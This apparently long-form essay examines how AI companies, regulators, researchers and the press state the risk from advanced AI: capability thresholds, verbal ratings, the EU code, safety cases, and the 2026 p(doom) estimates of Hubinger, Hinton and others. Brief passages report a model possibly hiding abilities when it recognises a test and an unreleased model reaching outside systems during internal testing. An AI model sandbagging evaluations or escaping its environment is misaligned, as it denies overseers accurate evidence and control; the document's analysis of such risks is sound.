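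Capability thresholds are attractive because testers can check them. Testers can find out whether a model solves a given kind of security problem without guessing how many criminals will use the model or how well their targets will defend themselves. But the harm also depends on those things, so no one can work out from the threshold alone how much risk the company is accepting.

Anthropic also rates the risk in words. In a report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, the company put the overall risk at "very low but not negligible". System cards, the documents that accompany a new model, contain similar ratings. In May, Anthropic (2026) concluded that catastrophic risks from releasing Claude Opus 4.8 "remain low" given its current safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, from June, gives a "very low alignment risk, though higher than for previous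 Sonnet models". Alignment risk here means the danger that a model acts against people's intentions, as opposed to a person misusing it.

In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported no new worrying signs compared with Claude Fable 5, whose alignment risk the company had assessed as very low. The blogger Zvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, quotes the rating more fully as "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview". Opus 4.6 was released before Mythos Preview, so by the company's own account the risk had risen since the report on Opus 4.6, while the rating was still "very low".

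Anthropic deserves some credit for disclosing that the risk had grown. But readers can't tell whether it grew by a tenth or a hundredfold, because they don't know what range "very low" covers. If the range ran from one in a million to one in a thousand, the risk could grow almost a thousandfold and still be "very low". The term could also describe both a one-in-a-thousand chance of a costly computer failure and a one-in-a-thousand chance of everyone dying, which call for very different responses.

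According to *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on LessWrong, Anthropic raised one of its thresholds but described the change as a clarification. Finding that Opus 4.8 falls short of the new threshold doesn't establish that it would have fallen short of the old one.

These official ratings are separate from the personal estimates that company heads give in interviews. Engels and colleagues cite a 2023 interview in which Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, put the chance that powerful AI escapes human control at 10–20%. His figure doesn't conflict with the company's "very low" rating, because the rating covers one model under present safeguards and his estimate covers systems that nobody has built yet. A company that assesses its models one at a time doesn't have to estimate the total risk.

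Häggström borrows the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's idea that everyone has a "Faust parameter", the highest probability of human extinction at which they would still go ahead with AI. Aaronson put his own at 2%. Häggström points out that a company and its competitors might each apply this limit to every new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, humanity would have about a 49% chance of surviving 35 of them (0.98^35). The total risk would be lower if the releases shared a cause of danger, such as training methods that can't produce controllable systems. But a limit on the risk from each model still doesn't limit the total risk unless someone also limits the number of models.

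### What the European code requires

The European Union has come closest to making companies estimate these risks. Its AI Act imposes safety duties on the makers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and in July 2025 the European Commission released a code of practice to help them comply. The code is voluntary, as CSET notes, but a company that doesn't sign still has to obey the Act.

Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), companies must estimate the probability and severity of each serious risk, but they don't have to use numbers. They may give a rating such as "moderate" or "critical", a combination such as "unlikely" with "high" impact, or a range of percentages with a range of damage in euros.

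AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* calls this a major advance on what companies did before. The article lists an estimate that "quantifies" probability and severity among the code's demands, but later mentions that an estimate in words will do. The advance is real but smaller than "quantifies" suggests. A company has to consider how likely a harm is, as well as whether it is possible, but it can choose a rating like Anthropic's.

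To decide whether a risk is acceptable, a company must define tiers of risk by what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. Adding estimates of risk is optional. The company also needs a safety margin that allows for tests that fail to bring out a model's full abilities, safeguards that people get around, and the accuracy of similar past assessments. It may go ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable. It must explain its reasons to the AI Office, the EU body that checks compliance, and state the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold.

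The margin is a sensible response to model uncertainty, since it requires companies to consider how their assessments might be wrong. But each company proposes its own tiers, margin and definition of acceptable risk. Two companies could both comply while accepting very different risks, and the AI Office would find it hard to tell when the ratings are in words rather than numbers.

The code goes further on dates, requiring a company to estimate when it will have a model that passes the highest tier it has reached so far. The company can give a range of dates or a full set of probabilities and may draw on surveys and forecasts, but it must state its assumptions. Officials can check these estimates within a few years. After several rounds, they would know which companies tend to be surprised by their own models, which would help them judge those companies' less checkable claims.

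OpenAI has been able to meet such rules without giving up its thresholds. In May 2026 it published a document explaining how its practices fit the EU code and a Californian law, and described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). In September the company's head of global affairs asked the US Congress for mandatory national rules that would also be "capability-based" (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*).

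### Limits borrowed from aviation and nuclear power

In older industries, regulators often state the limit on acceptable risk as a probability. Koessler and colleagues cite American aviation, where the chance of a failure that prevents an aircraft from flying and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In Britain, a nuclear plant is unacceptable if it exposes a member of the public to a risk of death above one in 10,000 a year. Below one in a million, the risk is "broadly acceptable". Between those two levels, an operator is expected under British safety law to keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

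Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) find in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that the safety practices emerging for advanced AI often fit poorly with such established methods, and may even undermine them. This criticism comes partly from an insider, since Ziosi helped lead the drafting of the EU code.

Koessler and colleagues propose risk thresholds for AI, which would limit the probability of a stated amount of harm. For instance, a company might promise that a new model won't raise the chance of a cyberattack causing a given amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points. It could use the limit directly, by estimating the risk before a release and adding safeguards until the estimate is within the limit, or indirectly, to decide where to set its capability thresholds.

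Suppose a company will accept an increase of at most 0.1 percentage points a year in the chance of a cyberattack that does $10 billion of damage. Its experts estimate that a model able to solve half the problems in a security test would add 0.05 points, and that one able to solve 80% would add 0.3. The company should then set its capability threshold somewhere between those two scores. Testers then only need to run the test to see whether a model exceeds the threshold. If it does, the company needs safeguards that would remove at least two-thirds of the risk added by a model scoring 80%.

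Koessler and colleagues prefer to use risk thresholds indirectly. They advise companies to define these thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. Even then, they want risk estimates to inform decisions but not determine them, because the estimates are still so unreliable. AI has caused few incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is scattered. For example, companies know what their models can do, while governments know more about who might want to misuse them.

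The indirect method still relies on the uncertain estimate. In the example, if the experts were wrong by a factor of ten, the threshold would be in the wrong place, but a reader of the company's policy would see only a test score. If the company published the 0.05 and the 0.3 along with the threshold, other experts could at least dispute them.

Choosing the limit is as hard as estimating the risk. Many regulators use the same limit for an individual's risk of death, one in a million a year, apparently because they copied it from each other. They agree far less about accidents that kill many people. For an accident with 1,000 deaths, British rules on transporting dangerous substances allow a yearly probability of one in a million, while Swiss rules on fixed installations and tunnels allow only one in 100 billion. The Swiss limit is 100,000 times lower, though both countries are rich and cautious.

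These limits can't be applied directly to extinction. An accident that kills 1,000 people with a probability of one in a million a year causes 0.001 expected deaths a year. To keep expected deaths that low when all 8 billion people are at stake, the yearly probability would have to be about one in 8 trillion. Even David Thorstad's estimate of 0.00002% by 2070, from his review of Carlsmith's argument, is about 30,000 times too high when converted to a yearly probability. Häggström also counts expected deaths, as Kent did for Compton's threshold, but he hesitates to forbid anything on that basis alone, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous harms leads to strange conclusions in other cases.

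Koessler and colleagues would allow a higher risk limit for a technology with greater benefits. Maritime regulators have tried to calculate how much benefit justifies a given risk by looking at aviation, using company revenue to measure the benefit. For AI, revenue would miss much of the benefit, since a scientific discovery can be worth far more to the public than it earns for the company.

### Estimates written to pass

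The best argument for requiring a number is that it forces people to commit themselves. If a regulator fixes the acceptable risk in advance, a company can't wait to see its results and then decide that they are acceptable. Numbers also make dangers comparable, so a company can set its thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons at the same level of expected harm. Two capability thresholds may involve quite different risks without anyone noticing. And if one company estimates a risk at one in 1,000 and a competitor with a similar model estimates it at one in 100,000, a regulator can ask which assumption accounts for the difference, which would be hidden if both companies had only called the risk "very low".

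But when the limit is fixed, companies may be tempted to adjust the estimate instead. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that companies could exploit the uncertainty to get the answer they need, "with an added veneer of plausibility". An interested party's estimate can be extremely low, as when General Electric put the odds of a failed reactor shutdown at one in 400 trillion.

A company could get its estimate under the limit without lying. It could choose a favourable baseline. Koessler and colleagues think that for existing dangers such as cyberattacks, it usually makes sense to count only the risk that a new model adds. But if competitors are about to release similar models, each company can claim that its own adds almost nothing, and all of them can go ahead. A company could also count harm over only 12 months, which would leave out a weapon that takes several years to develop. Or it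 could divide one danger into many and keep each just under the limit. American regulators of rocket launches once had three separate limits of 30 in a million for different kinds of accident, and later replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. A single limit prevents this kind of splitting for rockets, where everyone agrees on the list of accidents, but there is no agreed list for AI.

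Regulators could check the estimates or make their own, but they would need expertise and access to the models. Another remedy is to divide a risk into steps and give each step to a different assessor, so that nobody can deliberately steer the total. This risks the multiple-stage fallacy, because an assessor who sees only one step may not allow for the others. Each assessor would therefore need to know exactly what to assume.

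Häggström thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before release. He thinks they have failed to do so, and he puts the present risk well into double-digit percentages, though he admits others can contest that judgement. His demand is easier to defend than his estimate, because a company that can't support any number hasn't shown that the risk is small.

### Safety cases

A developer can take on that burden without producing a probability. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The idea comes from industries where failures can kill people. An AI company would state its claims, the conditions under which they hold, and the evidence for each, so that a critic could challenge a particular step.

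The 1946 report on igniting the atmosphere gave no probability, but it was close to a safety case because it set out its argument openly enough for a physicist to see exactly where to disagree. Safety cases can also be used alongside numbers. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators could ask for a safety case to see how a company reached its risk estimate.

A safety case depends on its evidence, however, and for AI that comes largely from tests. Häggström objects that no finite set of tests covers everything people will ask a model to do after release and, more seriously, that a model that recognises a test could hide what it is able or inclined to do. The tests are then informative only if the model isn't deceiving its testers, which is one of the things they are supposed to establish. In its report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic judged that the model wasn't deceptive enough to invalidate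 the evidence. That judgement may well have been right, but every later conclusion depends on it, and it will be harder to defend as models improve.

A safety case can also come too late if it is written only for a model's release. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned training run after an unreleased model had reached outside systems during internal tests. The EU code partly shares this problem, because it requires a full assessment at least before a model goes on the market but allows lighter checks during development.

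Requiring a safety case before a large training run would cover the earlier period. The company would have to argue about a model that doesn't exist yet, using trends and the behaviour of smaller models, so it could say little with confidence about the model's abilities, but it could say more about the systems around it. OpenAI responded to the incident by tightening its network access, its permissions and the sealed environments in which it runs models. These parts have known functions, and engineers can attack them, record how often they fail, and look for a single fault that would disable several at once. Engineers could use those failure counts in Rasmussen's fault trees for this part of the problem, though a capable model might still find a way out that nobody had thought of.

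## A researcher's "more than 10%" in September 2026

Anthropic's official documents describe the danger from its models in words such as "very low". In September 2026, a senior researcher there wrote on social media that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. News outlets in the United States, India and China repeated the figure within days. People who work on AI had shared such estimates for years, but mostly among themselves.

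### A name and a number

The term p(doom) started as slang. L'Express, a French-language Canadian newspaper, traces it to a Boston programmer in 2009, citing a 2023 New York Times article, and says that Eliezer Yudkowsky made it popular. In his 2023 essay *p(doom)*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus couldn't work out where the term came from. He describes a workshop in the San Francisco Bay Area where people gave their name and their p(doom) as an opening icebreaker.

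This is a poor way to collect estimates. People who answer aloud and in turn can easily drift towards the first few numbers they hear, which is why the Delphi method keeps answers anonymous. People at such a workshop also don't have to say which event or date they mean. But the exercise probably works well as an icebreaker, since a single number gives the others a rough idea of how worried a person is.

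Some people who gave a number didn't take it very seriously. Marcus quotes a talk in which Katja Grace, who runs the AI Impacts surveys, worked through a long calculation and arrived at 19%. She told her audience not to listen to that very much, because "I might change it tomorrow or something". She added that people could lower the probability, for example by learning more about what goes on inside AI systems.

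Aryeh Englander, a graduate student writing his dissertation on how to estimate p(doom), told Marcus that the term was a sort of in-joke that stood for more careful ideas. He thought people in policy discussions wanted the number because it affects how much they would give up to reduce the risk. In a comment under the essay, he suggested that they first decide which probabilities would change their actions. If someone would make the same choice at 10% as at 90%, there is no point in refining an estimate between the two.

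Warnings to politicians didn't always include a figure. When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, appeared with Marcus at a Senate hearing in May 2023, he described his worst fear as "significant harm to the world".

### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's reply

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build superintelligence. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake, and that Anthropic understood the stakes but kept racing because it believed nobody else would act responsibly.

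Coxon added that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade", and that this was not a marketing stunt. The passages the press quoted from his posts contain no percentage. Attack of the Fanboy's *Why Did Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resign?* reports that he thought a temporary ban on improving AI models might be necessary. He was more hopeful about cooperation between American companies, because he expected agreements to become more realistic as a result of incidents like the one in July, when OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

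Hours later Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He continued, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one.

Hubinger later added that the risk from existing models was "low", according to Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?*. This is consistent with his first post, because the 10% covers systems that companies may build over the next ten years. But it means he can't have been thinking of an equal risk every year, which would be about 1.05%. If almost all of the danger lay in the last five years, it would average about 2.1% a year then.

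### What Hubinger specified and what he left out

Hubinger defined his estimate more clearly than many people who give a p(doom). It covered the death of all humans, which excludes a disaster that leaves survivors or a future in which people live but hold no power. His deadline was about September 2036. Coxon's "end of the decade" is roughly six years earlier, so Hubinger could agree that researchers feared the earlier date without applying his own 10% to it.

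He also separated his own view from his colleagues', writing "we" about the belief that AI could kill everyone and "I personally" about the number. The Indian newspaper Financial Express noted that Anthropic had not assigned a 10% probability to extinction and that no hard data supported his claim.

"More than 10%" gives only a lower limit, so it could mean 11% or 60%. Whether this matters depends on what the reader wants to decide, as Englander suggested. Someone who would support slowing AI at any risk above 5% doesn't need a more precise estimate from Hubinger, but someone who would support it only above 50% can't tell whether he thinks the risk is that high.

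Hubinger didn't explain in the post how he arrived at the number. The lack of a plan for superintelligence is a reason to worry, but people who agree that there is no plan could still say 2% or 50%, depending on how soon they expect superintelligence and how hard they think it will be to control. A short post leaves little room for such reasoning, and his job gives him more relevant knowledge than most of the researchers in the AI Impacts surveys have. But readers can't check how much of the estimate comes from that knowledge.

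He also didn't state any conditions. On the most natural reading, 10% is his overall estimate and already allows for the chance that superintelligence won't arrive by 2036, or that governments will step in. If he meant the risk once superintelligence exists, and thought superintelligence had only a 50% chance of arriving by then, his overall estimate could be as low as 5%.

### How the number changed in the press

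CBS News reported the figure accurately in its headline, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Other outlets changed it. Leanne Maxwell's article for the San Francisco site SFist, *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (2026), quotes the whole post, but its headline omits "more than", which turns a lower limit into an estimate. The omission hardly matters if Hubinger's real figure is 12%, but if it is 40%, the headline understates it by a factor of four.

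Maxwell's opening sentence also adds a condition to the 10%, "without proper safeguards", that isn't in the post. A reader could conclude that the risk is 10% only if companies do nothing, and lower in practice. But Hubinger had just written that Anthropic was trying its best and might still fail.

Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything* gives Hubinger's probability in the summary under the headline, but not in the headline itself, which is about why companies can't act despite "knowing" that AI could kill all humans within the next decade. Hubinger thinks this is more than 10% likely, which is compatible with thinking that it probably won't happen.

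Two outlets attributed the number to the wrong person. *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, cites Business Insider and credits Coxon with predicting more than 10% within ten years. L'Express also names Coxon, and gives the figure as 10%. The mistake is understandable, since both men worked at Anthropic and posted within hours of each other. But it makes the estimate look like an accusation by someone who had just quit in protest, when it came from someone who still worked at the company and was partly defending it.

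The headlines usually used the shorter, simpler versions, and the articles often included enough of the post for a careful reader to correct them. Tim Harford was not sure why this post had drawn such a strong reaction when AI insiders had expressed the same concern before. He suggested the reason was its timing, soon after the Hugging Face attack, or possibly its "maniacally cheery exclamation mark".

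Other people in the field supported the warning without adding percentages. Common Dreams, an American news site, quotes Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, saying that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that humanity would be "quite lucky" to avoid all the bad outcomes at the current pace. Maxwell reports that Darren Jones, a former British Treasury minister, called for an international treaty on superintelligence.

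### Different events behind similar percentages

Commentators soon listed Hubinger's figure beside 10–20% from Geoffrey Hinton, 20% from Elon Musk and 10–25% from Dario Amodei. The list makes it look as if four well-informed people gave similar answers to the same question. The table gives the event and deadline behind each figure, and adds Grace's 19%.

| Person and date | Figure | Event | Deadline |
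|---|---|---|---|
| Grace, quoted in 2023 | 19% | "Doom" | None |
| Amodei, 2023 | 10–25% | Something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation | None |
| Musk, 2025 | 20% | "Annihilation" | None |
| Hubinger, 9 September 2026 | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years |
| Hinton, 9 September 2026 | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" | AI kills all humans | Ten years, from the interviewer's question |
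| Hinton, October 2026 | 10–20% | AI causes human extinction | The next few decades |

None of these people attached an explicit condition to the number, such as whether governments slow AI down. Amodei's event is much wider than Hubinger's. He gave his range in a podcast interview and was adding together several dangers, including people misusing AI and countries fighting over it. A war that killed a billion people could count, although most of humanity would survive. Someone could consistently give 20% for Amodei's event and 2% for Hubinger's. (Engels and colleagues cited Amodei for a different range and event, 10–20% for AI escaping human control.)

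Amodei's figure was also three years old when people compared it with Hubinger's. AI had advanced a great deal in that time, so he may have had good reason to raise or lower his estimate.

Even Hinton's two figures don't quite match. If AI had a 10% chance of killing everyone in each decade, the total over thirty years would be 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, which is above his range of 10–20% for the next few decades. The figures would be consistent if he expected most of the danger to come in the first decade. More likely, he wasn't making that sort of calculation, and his later remarks support this.

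### Hinton's "not unreasonable"

The interviewer, not Hinton, first raised the 10% figure in September. On 9 September, Victoria Derbyshire of the BBC's *Newsnight* asked him whether he would put the risk of AI wiping out humanity, perhaps in as little as ten years, above 10%. According to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*, he answered that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate to me" but that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". When Derbyshire repeated the first part of his answer, he said yes, and she replied, "Wow... oh my God."

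NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026) put that half in its headline. NDTV's own article opens by reporting that Hinton had called a chance of "more than" 10% not unreasonable. This goes slightly beyond his answer by adding "more than", the words that some headlines had cut from Hubinger's estimate.

Hinton's reply was also weak as independent support for Hubinger's number. Derbyshire had supplied the figure, and a person who finds 10% reasonable might have said the same of 5% or 20%. Hinton had named 10% himself in 2023, so the figure wasn't new to him, but agreeing with a number Hubinger had just published is much less informative than arriving at it separately.

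Hinton said it would be "very foolish" to think that the risk was only 1%, because people have never before made beings that may soon be smarter than they are. This seems to conflict with nobody knowing how to estimate the risk, unless his point is that anyone who puts it that low needs evidence. To be 99% confident of survival, a person would need good grounds for thinking that AI will stay under control, and Hinton doesn't think anyone has them. A sceptic could reply that the same lack of knowledge makes it hard to defend 10%, and that most frightening predictions about new technology have not come true.

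According to the Chinese article, he also said that the period in which such a disaster might happen had shortened from 30 to 50 years, to 10 to 20, and now to perhaps ten or less. If his 10% stayed the same while the period shrank from forty years to ten, the implied yearly risk would have risen about fourfold.

### A number meant as a warning

Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, publicly attacked Hinton's estimates in September. *辛顿回怼黄仁勋*, an article on the Chinese technology site DoNews, reports that he called all of Hinton's predictions wrong. Huang argued that the number came from neither science nor research, and that it wasn't scientific just because a scientist had said it.

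Hinton replied in an October interview with The Guardian. He said he wanted to convey that something extremely serious could really happen, not to make a prediction. He argued that nobody would get into a car if told it had a 10% chance of rolling over. People don't know exactly how serious the risk from AI is, but they can tell from the number that it is serious.

Huang was right that no research produces the 10–20% estimate, and Hinton more or less conceded this. But a poorly supported estimate can still turn out too low, so Huang would need his own evidence to call it wrong. Huang's company also earns most of its money from AI. Hinton's comparison to a car is weak because engineers can test how often a car rolls over, whereas his 10% expresses alarm, which 5% or 30% would have expressed about equally well. People who compare his 10–20% with Musk's 20% are treating a difference in emphasis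 as a measured difference.

The dispute brought the number more publicity. One headline about it, *Geoffrey Hinton warns Toast risk is 10-20% for humanity* (Shaw, 2026), included no deadline and no definition of the event beyond "toast".

### The Politico poll

The firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online about AI between 13 and 15 September for the news organisation Politico. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity. Another 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, so 63% saw at least a moderate risk. The margin of error was 2.2 percentage points.

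These answers can't be compared directly with Hubinger's number. The respondents chose words instead of percentages, and someone who thinks the risk is 10% might call it moderate or significant. "Eventually" also allows far more time than ten years. The 17% who chose "almost certain" seem much more worried than Hubinger said he was, unless they were thinking of the very distant future.

The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 48% of respondents supported a pause in AI development, 31% supported continuing, and 22% didn't know. About half thought that AI leaders who warn the technology could kill humanity believe what they say, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

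The poll began four days after Hubinger's post, so readers may connect the two. *AI Moral Panic Demands Leadership, Not Pandering* (2026), a column on the conservative American site Townhall, blames AI leaders for fanning a moral panic and points to an essay Amodei published just before the poll. It calls the poll result "quite a sea change in less than a year", citing a December 2025 poll in which Americans were about equally divided over data centres. A person can dislike data centres without fearing extinction, or the reverse, so the comparison doesn't show a change in either opinion.

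To find out whether the warnings had an effect, a pollster would need to have asked the same question shortly before and after them. Even then, it would be hard to isolate the effect of Hubinger's post, because Coxon's resignation, Hinton's interview and Amodei's essay came in the same week.

The Argument (2026), an American magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June and found that 27% already thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Voters who call extinction likely but rank other issues higher may not mean "likely" in the way a forecaster would.

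In Quinnipiac University's poll *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73% of respondents were concerned about a possible threat to human survival. The 27%, 63% and 73% figures measure different views, so listing them by date would give a false impression of a dramatic rise. The first counted people who thought extinction was likely, the second those who saw at least a moderate risk, and the third those who were only concerned.

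### Experts who decline to give a number

When an earlier interviewer asked Hinton to put a number on the chance of AI wiping out humanity, he laughed and said it was somewhere between 0 and 100%. He would add only that the outcome was "not inconceivable".

Marcus ruled out 0% and 100% in his essay but gave no figure in between. He doubted that anyone could foresee technology fifty or a hundred years ahead, so any honest range would have to be wide. He also found extinction hard to imagine, because it would mean killing people everywhere on Earth. He worried more about an incident that kills at least 1% of the population, about 80 million people today. He thought that was a lot more likely, but didn't put a percentage on it either.

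Marcus didn't think people should ignore a danger just because they couldn't estimate it. He pointed out that nobody can calculate the odds of a catastrophe from engineered organisms, yet people still take precautions against one.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in early September that the times called for "extreme caution". He gave no odds in the passages that CBS News quoted. He thought that the more ways AI systems surpass people, the harder it becomes to tell exactly how capable they are. This would be a good reason to avoid percentages, though he didn't offer it as one, because it is hard to defend an estimate of what future systems will do when the people building the present ones aren't sure what those can do.

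In his column, Harford wondered whether the "ritual exchange" of such estimates was a good way to start serious conversations about AI or to avoid them. Newspapers kept asking for estimates, and some of the Nordic experts whom *Svenska Dagbladet* asked in November declined to give one.

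## The argument that these probabilities should not guide policy

Marcus and some of the Nordic experts declined to give a number. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, want governments to disregard other people's numbers too. A forecaster can try to convince a sceptic by pointing to past cases, reasoning from a theory, or asking people to trust her judgement. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that none of these works for human extinction caused by AI. In a preface to the autumn 2026 reissue, they wrote that the newer estimates were no more rigorous than the old ones.

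They ask readers to imagine that the two of them announced an 80% chance of aliens landing on Earth within ten years. Everyone would ask for evidence. They think people forget to do this when the subject is AI because published probabilities usually come from a method with some grounding. Valentine (2026), in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, describes a financial adviser who tells a client her portfolio has a 0.05% chance of going bust, and later admits he was guessing. The client would be angry even if the guess was honest, because a figure like that from a professional implies a calculation.

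### Past cases

Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the choice of which records to use might change the estimate by only 20% or so. Political events are harder to match with past cases. Philip Tetlock's example is the possibility in 2015 that Greece would leave the euro. No country had ever left, but a forecaster could look at failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions.

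Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasting from precedent can work in politics, but they think extinction by AI is much less like anything that has happened before. People have compared it to the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. None of these comparisons helps a forecaster with the main unknowns, which are whether superintelligent AI is possible and whether people would lose control of it.

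Scott Alexander agrees that comparisons can't settle the matter. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he points out that humanity has made about a hundred major inventions since the start of farming and none killed everyone, which suggests a rate of about 0%. But he also counts about a dozen occasions on which a more intelligent species replaced its ancestor, and says the ancestor was wiped out every time, which suggests about 100%. (The second comparison is shaky biology, because an ancestral species can also disappear by evolving into its successor.) Anyone who prefers one comparison needs a further argument for it.

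However, Alexander argues that if past cases can't show that the risk is high, they can't show that it is low either. He was responding to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had argued that nobody can foresee the effects of a radical technology and that the world should go ahead with AI. Alexander calls this the safe uncertainty fallacy, treating "nobody knows" as if it meant "it'll be fine". If astronomers saw an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth, few people would be reassured by the lack of past visits to count.

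Another reason for Cowen's optimism is that he thinks people who speculate about the future for a long time become too pessimistic, because it is easier to describe how things fall apart than how they hold together. If he is right, existing estimates are probably too high, but his argument doesn't show by how much.

### Theory

A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Narayanan and Kapoor mention a story in which Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a thief at exactly two-thirds. He has worked out that the thief is searching for a jewel inside one of six busts of Napoleon. Everything else about the thief's behaviour is predictable, so Holmes only has to count the possibilities.

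Asteroid impacts are an example of a catastrophic risk whose probability can be based on evidence. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how the frequency falls as the size increases, so they can estimate how often a very large asteroid would hit the Earth. Data from nuclear weapons tests help show how large an asteroid would have to be to raise enough dust to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide.

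Nobody has a model of AI comparable to the asteroid model. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming that it must match the human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this far more tenuous than anything in the asteroid model. Even a correct estimate wouldn't show whether people could control such a system.

A computer simulation can make the lack of a theory harder to notice. In *The Doom Franchise*, Recht (2026) complains of the "illusory objectivity" that charts and simulations give to predictions of disaster. His main precedent is *The Limits to Growth*, a book from the 1970s whose simulation projected overpopulation and environmental collapse. The book shows how a simulation can lend authority to the assumptions people put into it, though it isn't a clear case of a failed forecast, because its main scenario placed the collapse in the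 twenty-first century.

Alexander replies in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, on Astral Codex Ten, that every estimate involves judgement, because someone has to decide informally how much to trust each model. Narayanan and Kapoor concede part of this, noting that no model can estimate the probability that it is wrong, so even the asteroid figure needs some judgement. But an astronomer uses judgement to adjust a model that fits thousands of observations, whereas someone estimating the risk of extinction from AI has to supply almost the whole number from judgement.

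### Judgement and track records

Narayanan and Kapoor call estimates based on judgement alone "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates for extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%. The reasons participants gave were mostly speculation that anyone could have offered. One was that AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster and accidentally wipe out humanity.

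People may still trust a forecaster who can't explain her number if she has often been right before. Alexander gives the example of Samotsvety, a team of leading forecasters. He argues that when its members give events a 17% chance, those events happen about 17% of the time, and that an oil trader who used their number would do better than one who guessed. He sees no reason to call that number anything other than the probability of the event. He asks readers to treat his own 20% estimate that AI will destroy all humans before 2100 the same way.

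But nobody can check the 20% as they can check the 17%. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that skill at forecasting one subject may not carry over to a very different one. If someone with an excellent record on elections announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year, her record would be no reason to believe her.

They also argue that a track record can't show whether a forecaster exaggerates small risks. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability, and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and each forecaster gets a different set of events. They estimate that each would need to make about a trillion forecasts for the first to have a 95% chance of getting the better Brier score. The second forecaster is wrong only about the 1% of events with a true probability below 1%, and by less than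 a percentage point each time, so luck on the other questions outweighs the difference.

That figure depends heavily on giving the two forecasters different events. If they forecast the same events, they get identical scores on everything above 1%, so luck on those questions doesn't affect the comparison. They would then need only about 80,000 questions, about 800 of them on events below the minimum. A simpler test is to collect 300 unrelated events to which a forecaster gave 1%. If none of them happened, the rule of three suggests that her 1% was too high.

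Researchers can therefore test whether a forecaster overestimates the probability of moderately rare events, though they can hardly do so for one-in-a-million events. Such tests would not show whether she overestimates the risk of extinction, because she might judge that subject differently. The lack of cases similar to extinction is a more serious obstacle than the difficulty of scoring forecasts of rare events.

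Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that published estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and in some circles a high p(doom) is a sign of commitment. They add that an unsure forecaster has an incentive to report the mean of her range, and a few high values can pull the mean well above the median. But the mean is the right number for a decision, as it was in the example of the three-step disaster.

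They acknowledge that forecasters might also underestimate the risk, but don't discuss the reasons, because people use high estimates to argue for restrictions. Focusing on high estimates is a reasonable way to decide who has to prove their case, but it can't show whether the estimates are too high overall.

### How often confident people are wrong

Research on overconfidence gives some idea of how far to trust judgement. In a typical experiment, people answer each question with a range that they are 90% sure contains the true figure. If they judge their own knowledge well, about one range in ten will miss. J. Edward Russo and Paul Schoemaker tested managers in several industries and reported in *Managing Overconfidence* (1992) that the managers' 90% ranges often missed about half the time or more.

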